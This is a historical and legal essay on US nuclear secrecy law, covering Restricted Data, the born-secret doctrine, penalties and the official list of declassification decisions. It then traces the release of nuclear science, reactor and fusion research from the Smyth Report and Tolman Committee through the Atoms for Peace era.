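# Declassification and lasting secrecy of nuclear weapons knowledge since 1945, and what they imply for hazardous knowledge produced by AI

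## What United States law makes secret about nuclear energy

In the United States, law and official practice control who may know, and who may publish, facts about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. These controls grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and since 1946 they have rested on the Atomic Energy Act. Over the following decades the government released most of the science, reactor technology and production history of its nuclear programme. It has kept secret most of weapon design and much of uranium enrichment, the process of raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium for use in reactor fuel or weapons. These decisions about what to release have drawn new interest because AI systems may now produce hazardous technical knowledge, and governments face a similar question about what to keep secret.

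The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body, controlled nuclear information from 1947 to 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration then did so for less than three years, until the Department of Energy (DOE) took over in 1977. The statute's provisions on secrecy still refer to "the Commission", but the DOE now acts in its place.

### Two kinds of secret

Most American government secrets are national security information. Such information becomes secret only when an authorized official judges that disclosing it would harm the country and classifies it under rules that the president sets by executive order.

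Nuclear secrets belong to a separate legal category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946 and redefined slightly in 1954. It covers "all data" on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", on the production of "special nuclear material" (in practice, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data on these subjects fall outside the category only if the government has declassified them or moved them into another category.

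This definition applies regardless of how dangerous a fact is or who found it. Arvin Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of American security classification, identifies two consequences that distinguish Restricted Data from other secrets. First, a fact that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it. Second, the government need not own or control the information. The Atomic Energy Act therefore covers what private people work out for themselves as well as the government's own information, which is all that an executive order on ordinary secrets covers.

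### One finding in three pairs of hands

If a physicist finds a new way to enrich uranium, what happens next depends on where she works. The Department of Energy's rule *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) sets out the procedure for each case and binds every federal agency with access to Restricted Data.

If she works in a government laboratory, she must protect her draft at the highest level it might need until someone rules on it. She gives it to a derivative classifier, who is trained in the relevant field and compares the draft with the DOE's classification guides, which are detailed lists of which facts are secret and at what level. If a finding is too new to appear in any guide, the question goes to the director of the DOE's Office of Classification, and the draft stays protected as Secret until the answer comes.

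To classify the finding, the director must conclude that it falls within the statutory definition and that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk" to the country. In judging that risk, the director considers how widely known the information already is, whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist group towards a weapon, and whether publication would expose American weapons to countermeasures or damage foreign relations. The director also considers, in favour of release, the information's value to public discussion and economic growth, and any savings to government programmes. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director may not classify the information. Officials also may not use the category to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition.

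If the same physicist works for a company that does classified nuclear work under a government contract, the contract carries the same obligations and the steps are the same. If the company has no contract and paid for the research itself, the director's decision is not enough. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that private information is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the task. The DOE must then announce the determination in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but need not reveal anything about the content. Quist dates the first use of this procedure to June 2001, when the Secretary applied it to a privately developed laser method of enrichment.

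A student working alone with library books is in the same legal position as the company without a contract. The Act lets her have the idea but forbids her to share it with anyone who lacks authorisation, which includes almost everyone she knows. Quist observes that she could even lose the right to keep her own notes, because she has no security clearance and no official need to know what is in them. No comparable rule would have applied if she had worked out an equally sensitive fact about, say, submarine tactics.

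### The dispute over "all data"

The view that such facts are secret as soon as they exist, whoever produces them, is called "born secret" or "born classified". It rests on the words "all data". Quist infers that Restricted Data is classified because the Act provides for declassifying it; the Act's definition does not call it "classified".

The text favours the broad reading of what Congress intended. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, readers are to construe the intent of Congress from the words used, and "all" leaves little room for a narrower meaning. Congress could also have narrowed the phrase when it rewrote the Act in 1954, but did not. The drafting history that Quist recounts also supports the broad reading. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators found that they could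 not draw the line between the two. Early in 1946, news of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada strengthened an existing worry that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave too little protection. The law that passed that August put nearly everything under control and left it to the AEC to decide what to release.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), doubts that the law's creators foresaw how later readers would interpret it. McMahon presented the definition as a limit on official power, because Congress had fixed the category itself and the AEC could narrow the scope of the crime by releasing data but could never widen it. Alarm about espionage is also poor evidence of what Congress thought about a citizen who discovers something independently, since spies steal secrets that a government already holds. The law's wording favors the broad reading, but the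 evidence about its purpose supports that reading less strongly. No court has decided whether the broad reading is correct. The one lawsuit that raised the question against an unwilling publisher, over an article in *The Progressive* magazine in 1979, ended without a final ruling.

The DOE's practice falls between the two positions. Under its 2018 rule, new information is "presumed" to be Restricted Data until the director decides, which is close to born secret. Yet the rule also makes undue risk a condition of classifying anything new, and says that the DOE "may" classify private information, as though it were not secret already. Quist objected to similar language in an earlier version of the rule. He argued that if the Act itself makes a fact secret, officials cannot classify it; they can only recognise that it fits the definition and then decide whether to release it. He doubted that the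 Act allowed the discretion that the rule assumed. On the strict reading, the student's calculation is secret as soon as she finishes it, whereas on a plain reading of the rule's provision for private work, it becomes secret only after the Secretary has signed.

### Penalties and injunctions

The criminal penalties depend on the offender's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation faces imprisonment for life or for any term of years, a fine of up to $100,000, or both a term of years and a fine. A person who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" that the data will be put to such use faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. These penalties apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully, so they cover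 researchers who disclose their own findings. Acquiring Restricted Data with hostile intent carries the same maximum penalty as disclosing it with that intent. The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for the gravest cases until Congress removed it in 1969.

A scientist or journalist who publishes out of curiosity or public spirit may not have committed either disclosure offence, but the government can still seek a court order against them. Under the U.S. Code's section on injunction proceedings, the Attorney General may ask a court to forbid an act by anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. The section does not require hostile intent, and it can be used before publication, when an order can still keep the information from spreading. U.S. courts are ordinarily very reluctant to stop a publication in advance, which is why the born-secret doctrine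 has attracted constitutional objections as well as historical ones.

The rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses civilian reactors, contain no exact counterpart to this power for ordinary secrets. NRC's *Violations* provides for court orders against breaches of the Atomic Energy Act and related law, but for national security information it simply refers to the requirements and sanctions of the executive order.

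### The test for release

Every fact within the definition starts out secret, and the 1946 Act allowed the AEC to release data only if it could do so without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". Quist calls this a severe test. Taken literally it is, because almost any technical fact about reactors or materials might help a foreign programme a little, and even a little help is an adverse effect.

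In 1954 Congress changed the wording of the standard for declassification. Under the section that follows *Policy of Commission* in the U.S. Code, the agency must determine from time to time which data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and must then declassify them. The word "undue" allowed officials to accept some danger in return for some benefit, whereas the old wording had them consider only the danger. Congress also told the agency to keep Restricted Data under continuous review, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the stated reasons for spreading knowledge. The 1946 text had listed only scientific progress.

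The provision does not define "undue". The Department of Energy tries to give the word content through the considerations its director weighs, and it applies the same list whether it is deciding to classify a new fact or release an old one. Under the department's rule, officials also presume that six kinds of information are Restricted Data, among them detailed weapon designs (including those of retired weapons), the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material, and the special features of naval reactors. They presume that fourteen other kinds are open, including basic science, civilian power reactors, magnetic fusion technology, and anything that relates solely to public health or the environment. Enrichment technology is an express exception to the openness of civilian nuclear power. These presumptions can be overcome in a particular case, but whoever wants a different result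 has to justify departing from them.

Declassification is also less final than it once seemed. Quist reports that officials used to read the Act as barring them from reclassifying Restricted Data after declassifying it. Under the current rule, the director may classify new information in a subject that is already open, unless that information has spread widely in the published literature.

### Secrecy without an end date

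Ordinary national security information can become declassified without anyone acting. Officials set how long the classification lasts when they classify the information, and the executive order provides for automatic declassification on a particular date or event or, with exceptions, after a set number of years.

Restricted Data stays secret until an official decides to declassify it. The DOE's rule excludes it from automatic declassification, however old it is. Several things can lead to that decision. The department reviews its classification guides at least once every five years, anyone may propose a declassification in writing, and requests for particular documents can prompt a new review. Restricted Data that gets out without permission keeps its legal status, although a sufficiently authoritative or credible disclosure will lead the DOE to consider declassifying it. Meanwhile, people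 with access may not confirm or correct what has appeared, because a comment from someone who knows the facts can do more harm than the leak.

The two systems conflict in the archives, where a box of old diplomatic or military papers may contain a few nuclear facts. Since October 1998, the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* has required agencies to check records page by page before declassifying them, unless the records are highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets. The Secretary of Energy must also report any known accidental releases to Congress every two years. A single page of Restricted Data can delay the release of a file whose other contents would have opened on schedule.

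### Formerly Restricted Data

Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. Congress created the category in 1954 for information that relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile size or deployment locations. The armed forces needed this information in their daily work, and the special clearances for Restricted Data got in the way. When the DOE and the Department of Defense agree that information concerns military use and that ordinary safeguards will protect it adequately, they move it from Restricted Data to this category, and soldiers can then see it with their military clearances.

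The transferred information still does not become public with age, and the government may share it with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation. The two departments can declassify it only if they jointly decide that publication poses no "unreasonable risk", and if they disagree, the president decides. They may also return information on weapon design to the stricter category if the military need that justified moving it has faded. A similar arrangement with the Director of National Intelligence covers information about other countries' nuclear programmes. That information also falls within "all data", and intelligence agencies could hardly use it without the arrangement.

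### Facts, documents and the official list of releases

A declassification action is an official decision that a particular fact or concept is no longer secret. The fact may then appear anywhere, and a single action can free passages in thousands of reports. But a report that also contains a fact that is still secret remains classified, at least until someone removes the secret part. A historian may therefore find that the papers on a subject are still closed decades after the government declassified the subject itself.

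For a long time the public had little way of knowing which facts had been declassified. Scientists in a field might hear of a decision and publish accordingly, but news of most decisions went only to the classification officers who needed it. In June 1994 the Department of Energy began publishing a compilation of these decisions. The seventh edition, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), arranges them by subject and numbers each by its year and its order within that year. The first entry under mathematics is 46-1, the first decision of 1946. It covers "Methods of applied mathematics and computation if illustrated on declassified subjects", so a mathematician could publish a method, but not with a worked example from a secret project. Entries 47-1 and 48-1 cover the same subject, and 48-1 opens pure and applied mathematics generally, provided that the work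 reveals nothing secret on other grounds.

The number 46-1 also appears beside entries on chemistry, metallurgy and laboratory instruments, because one action can cover many topics. The number of actions per year is therefore a poor measure of how much the government released. Many entries include exceptions, printed in italics, showing what stayed secret at the time of the decision. The government later dropped some of these exceptions, but the superseded entries remain for completeness, so finding the current position on a subject means following it to its latest entry.

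The compilers searched more than half a century of files left by three agencies and several reorganisations, and they warn that they may have missed some decisions. They kept as close to the original wording as they could, even where it was terse or inconsistent. Most of their source documents remain classified because of their other contents. The list omits proposals that officials rejected, anything decided after the edition's date of 1 January 2001, and most of the reasons for the decisions it records. Historians can use it to find out when a subject was declassified and with what reservations, but they have to look elsewhere for the arguments for declassifying it or keeping it secret.

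## The first sorting of wartime secrets, 1945 to 1952

During the war the Manhattan Project treated everything as secret, including basic physics, so nobody had to decide which secrets mattered most. That changed in August 1945. The world now knew that the bomb existed, and the people who had built it wanted to talk about it and use what they had learned. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification, because it revealed that a uranium bomb would work. The second was the bombing of Nagasaki, which revealed the same about a plutonium bomb. The third, by his count, was the Smyth Report, a book-length official account of the project that the War Department released within days of the second bomb.

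### Why the government published the Smyth Report

Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist and consultant to the project, took on the report in March 1944. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leading administrators of American wartime science, had proposed it because they wanted citizens to know enough about atomic energy to decide what the country should do with it. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, supported publication because he wanted to protect its secrets. About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that Groves feared the secrets would leak out bit by bit unless these people had a clear limit on what they could say. They could discuss whatever Smyth had printed, but everything else remained secret. In his foreword, Groves threatened to use the Espionage Act against anyone who disclosed or obtained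 the rest without permission. He had learned at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, that local reporters dug harder when he told them nothing than when he told them a little.

Opponents argued that the report gave away too much and would help the Soviet Union. The British, who had contributed to the work, disliked the idea but gave way under pressure. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, seems to have hesitated too. In what appears to be a diary entry, reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), he accepted a carefully prepared statement as the "lesser evil" and admitted that Groves's support had influenced him. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman heard the arguments on both sides and ordered the report's release.

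### The rule for its contents

Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman, a Caltech scientist who advised Groves, had written the rules for the report in May 1945. A fact had to be important for understanding the project or of real use to American scientists, and it had to be fairly harmless. A fact counted as harmless if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it once they knew that the project had succeeded. It also counted if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The report could not describe the actual construction of a bomb.

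Quist says that a fact had to be known or deducible, and also either irrelevant to bombs or easy to discover. The text he quotes joins these conditions with "or", so meeting one would be enough. This looser reading fits Smyth's published book better, because the book explained why the army had set up the Los Alamos laboratory and who ran it. Those facts had no bearing on making a bomb, but no outside scientist could have deduced them.

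Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, uses Smyth's letters to show how Groves wanted to apply the rules. The report could include basic nuclear physics but had to omit the bomb design work, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, on the ground that an ordinary scientist without the project's materials could hardly repeat that work. Groves also wanted more names in the report, because people who felt cheated of credit might reveal secrets while claiming it. The finished report had only two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, and chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years afterwards. Wellerstein attributes the bias towards physics partly to security and partly to the physicists who dominated the project's leadership and thought of the bomb as their own achievement.

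### Whether the report helped the Soviet Union

Smyth first answered his critics in print in 1962, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*. He wrote that before the American project got under way in 1940, scientists everywhere knew the basic principles of fission and of every isotope separation method the project later used. Once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could work, he argued, any great industrial country could build one in time. He said his report had left out much of what that country's engineers would need, such as the nature of the barriers in the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium, and a reactor effect that had nearly stopped Hanford from operating. He added that the United States had never officially released anything on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one very quickly.

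The hydrogen bomb comparison is weaker than it looks. By then the Soviet Union had its own nuclear industry and had received reports from spies, so its speed is little evidence of how much time the 1945 report had saved it. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter from the same history of security classification as Quist's, also rates the report's contents as very helpful to any country that wanted nuclear weapons, and holds that the project's leaders accepted this harm because they thought the benefits were greater. Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible, and from the report foreign governments could also learn which ways of making bomb material the Americans had thought worth building plants for, which a government deciding where to spend its money would have wanted to know.

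Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much any foreign programme owed to American publications or to spies. He conceded that continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, but in 1962 he no longer thought this very important. The delay would have seemed more important to anyone who expected a war in the late 1940s. None of these American accounts draws on Soviet records, so they cannot establish what Soviet engineers did with the information Smyth disclosed.

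### The Tolman Committee

Groves did not at first intend to release anything more. Truman had ordered a halt to new disclosures, and Groves expected Congress to pass a law soon that would relieve him of the problem. According to Wellerstein, he realised by about the end of October 1945 that no such law would come soon. Scientists were pressing for freedom to publish, and *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by the Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI), adds that contractors wanted the army to release reports on their wartime work. In early November Groves turned to Tolman, who headed a committee of seven scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Six of them met in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November, and the committee submitted its first report on 17 November.

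The committee's members doubted that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long term. They thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much of it if war was likely within five or ten years, but that the same control would leave the country disastrously weak perhaps twenty years later. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed weapon papers for the project, described the committee's work in *Physics Today* in November 1950. He traced its outlook to the war, when its members had been under intense pressure to fill gaps in scientific knowledge.

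The committee listed eight considerations in favour of release. Six were about the progress of science and technology, military as well as civilian, and the other two were about whether outsiders already knew a fact or could easily find it out. It weighed these against possible damage to military security, to the American position in international talks, and to the government's patents. It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided against it. It expected the weight of each consideration to shift as general knowledge grew and the international situation changed.

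With these criteria the members sorted the project's knowledge into three classes:

| Class | What belonged in it | Examples | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct application to nuclear materials or weapons | Laboratory instruments, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, medical research | At once |
| II | Knowledge of value to science or industry that also bore directly on production or weapons | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, operation of production units | Depending on how likely and how near war seemed |
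| III | Knowledge of immediate military use and little value to science or industry | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures, key technical achievements | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

The committee put fluorine chemistry in Class I because industry needed it, although the diffusion plant relied on it too. It hoped that releasing elementary reactor theory might lead others to build small reactors. It put stockpile and output figures in Class III partly for the constitutional reason that the President and Congress, rather than scientists, should decide when to disclose military policy. Manley complained five years later that nobody had settled how they would decide. When Senator McMahon proposed discussing whether to release the stockpile's size, a remark from the President quickly ended the matter.

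### What the 1946 guide opened

Truman approved the policy in March 1946, and the project issued its first declassification guide on March 30. The guide was secret. Reviewers received only the parts they needed for their fields, because the full guide would have given an overall picture of the project.

The Department of Energy's list of declassification decisions shows that the guide released much of the science that Groves had kept out of the Smyth Report. Scientists could now publish the basic chemistry of uranium, plutonium and thorium, and the metallurgy of uranium and thorium, but the list has no 1946 entry for the metallurgy of plutonium. The guide also released the nuclear physics of all ordinary materials and of a few special ones, such as beryllium and deuterium. The nuclear properties of uranium and plutonium do not appear on the list until 1948, so until then physicists could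 not describe how uranium nuclei behaved when neutrons struck them, apart from what Smyth had already printed. Information about production plants and weapons stayed secret.

Many papers could be released only if they left out the context of the work. An author could publish the theory of the centrifuge or of diffusion, or describe a radiation counter, but could not mention the secret plant where the project had used it or why it was developed. Manley recounts the arguments that followed among reviewers. Some held that a laboratory's name on a paper revealed to a rival where American interest lay. Others replied that a competent rival would see the value of a result whoever had signed it. Some also objected that collecting released facts in one volume did more damage than leaving them scattered, and others answered that an active competitor would collect them himself. Another question was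 whether a more accurate value of a nuclear constant from the project deserved protection if everyone had known the rough value before the war.

Declassification went slowly at first. A laboratory director and a specialist reviewer had to examine each document before the project's declassification office ruled on it. The army also refused to release anything the guide did not specifically list, until the scientists persuaded it to trust the reviewers' judgement. The reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946, a total that many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant. The four senior reviewers shared some of this impatience. "The facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information," they told Groves in August 1946, and they thought that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two would harm the country.

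### From single papers to whole fields

The Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947 and kept the Tolman policy, although the new Atomic Energy Act set a stricter test for release. That year its reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 documents they examined. Most of these fell under categories that the committee had already opened, so the high approval rate shows that the guide worked, but not that the AEC was opening new subjects.

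Some of the knowledge also belonged to Britain and Canada, which had helped produce it during the war. If one of the three countries released a fact, the others could gain little by keeping it secret. In March 1947 the AEC told its reviewers that, on certain topics, publication abroad did not count as permission to publish in the United States. That November, delegates from the three countries met in Washington to agree on common rules, and their work led to the revised guide of 15 March 1948.

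The new guide opened subjects more broadly. In 1946 officials had released "all nuclear properties of non-classified substances". In 1948 they released the nuclear properties of all isotopes, including those of uranium and plutonium, except the ones listed in tables or under specific headings. They treated chemistry similarly, except for reactions that the plants used or might reasonably use. A scientist who wanted to publish could now presume that a subject was open unless the guide listed an exception. In some places, though, the guide was narrower than the 1946 rules. Methods of measuring the isotopes in a sample had been free since 1946, but the guide now allowed them for heavy elements only up to a certain accuracy.

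Every paper still had to pass through review. The Tolman Committee had suggested in January 1946 that the government declassify certain fields as a whole, but Manley recalls a "panicky attitude" after the war, when many people wanted complete secrecy for anything remotely connected with the atom. In September 1948 the AEC listed areas of research that were normally unclassified and let laboratory directors release papers in them on their own authority. Manley called such research "born declassified". Sixty per cent of the 1,250 papers released in 1949 never went to the central office.

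The classification of weapons information changed much less, except for information on the effects of explosions. Civil defence planners needed to know what a nuclear explosion does to people and buildings, and military officers needed to know much more about how to use the weapon. In August 1948 the AEC set up a Weapon Effects Classification Board under Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. The board helped decide what soldiers could see with ordinary military clearances, an early version of what became Formerly Restricted Data. The AEC also declassified some information on weapon effects on the board's advice. The Tolman Committee had placed the design, behaviour and use of weapons together in Class III, but the board made it possible to treat knowledge of what an explosion does separately from knowledge of how to produce one.

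### The Soviet test and Klaus Fuchs

Soviet espionage had its largest effect on the law in early 1946, while Congress was working on the Atomic Energy Act. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book, reports that Groves himself leaked the news of the Canadian spy ring at that time. According to the review, the category of Restricted Data might never have existed without this leak. The strict law was already three years old when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

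Under the Tolman Committee's criteria, the Soviet test was a reason both to release more information and to withhold it. The test ended the American monopoly that delay was supposed to protect, but it also made an atomic war easier to imagine, and the committee had tied the release of Class II to the chance of war. Neither Manley nor Quist attributes any particular release or refusal to the test. Manley, writing fourteen months after it, saw no substantial change in policy since the Act. In mid-1949, before the test, the AEC had created a separate classification office, partly because it no longer wanted the officials who promoted publication to control secrecy as well.

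On 2 February 1950 the AEC learned that Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked on the bomb in the United States and then on Britain's own programme, was a Soviet spy. As a result, the Americans shared far fewer technical secrets with Britain. The exchange had already been in doubt because members of Congress and at least one commissioner worried that the Act forbade it, although the three wartime partners had held new talks in September and November 1949. The three countries kept meeting to coordinate what each would declassify, and held their sixth such conference in April 1953.

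Publication continued at home. In June 1950 the AEC announced that it would keep information on weapons secret and leave basic science free unless it was directly related to weapons. Manley thought this a significant step if the commission meant it literally, because officials had until then withheld basic science that was only indirectly related to weapons. For subjects in between, the AEC asked whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. This test was less strict than the wording of the 1946 Act.

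A new guide followed on 15 November 1950, nine months after the Fuchs news. Declassifications that year covered most of pure and applied chemistry, more uranium metallurgy and several nuclear properties of uranium and plutonium. Officials also divided reactors into classes. In 1948 they had released only what helped to teach reactor theory or to describe reactors as research tools, and had expressly excluded the design of small reactors. Now scientists could publish the theory of certain listed reactors, including calculations of the best arrangement of their fuel. This permission did not cover other reactors, and most power reactor technology stayed secret until after the 1954 Act.

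Officials were more cautious about enrichment in 1950 than in 1946. Several entries repeat an earlier release, for instance on ion beams or fluorine compounds, but add a new reservation. The Soviet test and the Fuchs case may have prompted this, or the reviewers may simply have become more exact. In 1952 the AEC nevertheless released the engineering of individual electromagnetic enrichment units, provided that nobody identified them as parts of the production plant.

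*Declassifying Classified Information* concludes that relatively little was declassified under the 1946 Act, and attributes this to the strict test and the need for the commissioners' approval. That is true of production technology and weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with the record on basic science, all of which was open by 1953 according to the Department of Energy's later account. The department's list shows no general slowdown after 1949.

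### Openness against delay

People could argue for secrecy as a means of delay without believing that it would last. In March 1946, the State Department published *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946), which Oppenheimer helped to write. The report conceded that sharing even theoretical knowledge could speed up a rival's work. A few years' delay would be worth a great deal if war came within those years. According to Wilson, Oppenheimer preferred controlling nuclear materials to controlling knowledge.

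Advocates of openness answered that secrecy would also slow the United States. The AEC accepted much of this argument in its policy statement for 1949, which listed the country's essential assets as experienced industry, knowledgeable scientists and technical momentum. Many of the people involved worked outside the commission and could contribute only with access to information. Harris (2021) notes in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that even Edward Teller, who wanted more powerful weapons, thought secrecy delayed their development.

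The advocates of openness had the better argument about basic science, because other countries could measure the same facts themselves and American researchers in many fields needed them. Their case was much weaker for production technology and weapon design, because a rival would need years and large sums to reproduce that work and few Americans outside the programme had any use for it. The Tolman Committee's warning of disastrous weakness within twenty years was never really tested, since the government released the basic science long before then.

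Neither argument accounted for officials who would use secrecy to protect themselves. The Tolman Committee had placed all medical research in Class I, for immediate release, unless it revealed information that was secret for other reasons. But Quist reports that in 1947 and 1948, AEC officials told their classification staff not to declassify documents on the Manhattan Project's radiation experiments on humans. Their reasons included public relations, the risk of lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment".

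## Atoms for Peace and the release of reactor and fusion research, 1953 to 1959

In early 1953 no American company could own a nuclear reactor. The 1946 Act reserved reactors and their fuel for the government, and most of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear power station was Restricted Data. Since 1951 the AEC had cleared small teams from utilities and manufacturers to study the subject, but their members could not discuss it with uncleared colleagues, investors or parts suppliers. By the end of 1959 the AEC had released nearly all of this knowledge, as well as its research on controlled nuclear fusion, the attempt to get useful energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones.

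### Diplomacy, rivals and customers

The Atoms for Peace policy took its name from a speech President Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Britain had tested its first bomb the year before, and the Soviet Union had exploded a thermonuclear device that August. Eisenhower said that other nations, possibly all of them, would eventually gain the knowledge that several now had. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation.

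The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of this proposal, began work in 1957 with two duties that are hard to reconcile. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

American officials hoped for influence as well as goodwill. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites a December 1957 National Security Council report that argued American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. On this view, a country that bought its reactor and fuel from the United States would have something to lose by building a bomb.

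That plan worked only if other countries wanted American reactors, and the United States had competitors. The Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to an electricity grid in 1954, and Britain opened its Calder Hall power station, which also made plutonium for weapons, in 1956. American manufacturers could hardly compete abroad if the law forbade them to describe their reactors.

Secrecy caused trouble at home too, because a utility considering a new power station has to show drawings and performance figures to its banks, insurers and safety regulators. On the born-secret reading of the law, even a company's own improvements would have been secret until the AEC released them.

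### What the 1954 Act allowed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which took effect on 30 August, let companies own and run reactors under an AEC licence, although the government kept ownership of the fissile material in the fuel until 1964. Inventors could now patent processes for generating nuclear energy, which the 1946 Act had forbidden. For their own commercial purposes, companies could also see Restricted Data on producing energy and making nuclear material. From 1955 the AEC issued access permits that let a firm's cleared employees read secret reports relevant to civilian uses.

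Under the Act, the United States could sign agreements for cooperation with other countries and send them reactors, fuel and some Restricted Data in return for a promise not to use them for weapons.

Access permits were a poor basis for an industry because holders had to clear their staff and lock up their papers, and could not publish what they learned from them. Declassification removed these burdens for everyone, but it also released the information to foreign governments that had made no promises in return. The AEC could accept that drawback under its new undue risk standard.

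### Power reactors and the first Geneva conference

The earliest releases came before the new Act. In 1953, according to the Department of Energy's list of declassification decisions, the AEC released "certain data" on reactors that used natural or slightly enriched uranium, limited to what was needed to judge whether power reactors were feasible. In the same action, it also declassified some methods of producing uranium, graphite and heavy water, and released figures for individual research reactors so that universities could teach with them. The 1950 guide had kept those reactors partly secret.

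In 1954 the AEC declassified data on how radiation affects reactor components. In 1955 it released fabrication methods for two kinds of fuel, extended its release of feasibility data to reactors in general, and released more information on research reactors, including how to make their fuel. By then, a utility could work out whether it wanted a nuclear power station, but its engineers could not have designed one from the open literature.

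In August 1955 the United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva, chaired by the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha. Delegates from 73 countries attended and submitted more than a thousand papers. The Americans flew in a small research reactor, ran it for visitors and sold it to Switzerland afterwards. Soviet scientists described their power station. Physicists from both sides of the Cold War compared nuclear constants they had measured separately and in secret, and found that their values largely agreed. This agreement was direct evidence for what Smyth and the wartime project's reviewers had argued, that other countries could measure such facts for themselves.

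French and American chemists also gave papers on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and leftover uranium from used reactor fuel. Reprocessing had the closest connection to weapons of any subject discussed at Geneva, because a country with a reactor and a reprocessing plant can obtain plutonium. It also had a civilian justification, since engineers expected uranium to be scarce and planned to recover plutonium as fuel for later reactors. France had developed its own process and chose to describe it, which left the Americans with less to protect.

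The largest release came in 1956. Under Action 56-6, the AEC declassified all the information needed to design, build and operate civilian power reactors, along with the chemical processing of the fuel from them. It also declassified the purification of zirconium, a metal used to encase fuel, and nuclear data on reactors, except data that had or might have significance for weapons. The same action included two enrichment methods that the government had abandoned.

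With this action the AEC opened the whole subject of civilian power reactors, apart from listed exceptions, as it had done with nuclear physics in 1948.

The AEC still had to decide which reactors counted as civilian, and for the next few years it did so one at a time. It declassified a reactor for a merchant ship in 1958 and the Enrico Fermi reactor, a power plant project in Michigan, in 1959. Also in 1959, it released all remaining information on chemistry and chemical processing, except what would reveal the quantity or specifications of the material the government was producing for military purposes. In 1961 the AEC extended declassification to new work that originated in the civilian reactor field for civilian purposes, provided it incorporated no secrets from elsewhere, so a company engineer who improved a power reactor no longer had to wait for a decision on whether the idea was secret.

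### Fusion and the second Geneva conference

The AEC had funded fusion research since the early 1950s under the name Project Sherwood. Nobody had a working machine, but officials worried that a successful one would give off enough neutrons to make large amounts of plutonium. The research also shared some of its physics with the hydrogen bomb.

In 1955 the AEC admitted its interest in fusion, named the sites doing the work and said that it concerned reactions between hydrogen isotopes. Scientists could publish the design of a component or measuring instrument if they did not reveal its connection with the project. Reviewers had used the same approach in 1946 to release the theory behind the enrichment plants.

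Two actions in 1957 went much further. One released a large body of theory about plasmas, the hot ionised gases in which fusion takes place, and the fact that experiments had produced fusion neutrons. It also released American experiments on one method of confining plasma, but only those done before 1 May 1956. The list includes no reason for that date. A few days earlier, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, had surprised British scientists with a public lecture at their Harwell laboratory on Soviet fusion experiments. The other action released the design and performance of another group of American devices.

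The AEC still withheld any method of reaching high temperatures that was "a significant step" towards a working fusion reactor. Scientists could publish failed experiments but might have to keep successful ones secret, so the rule most restricted discussion among those who most needed to compare results.

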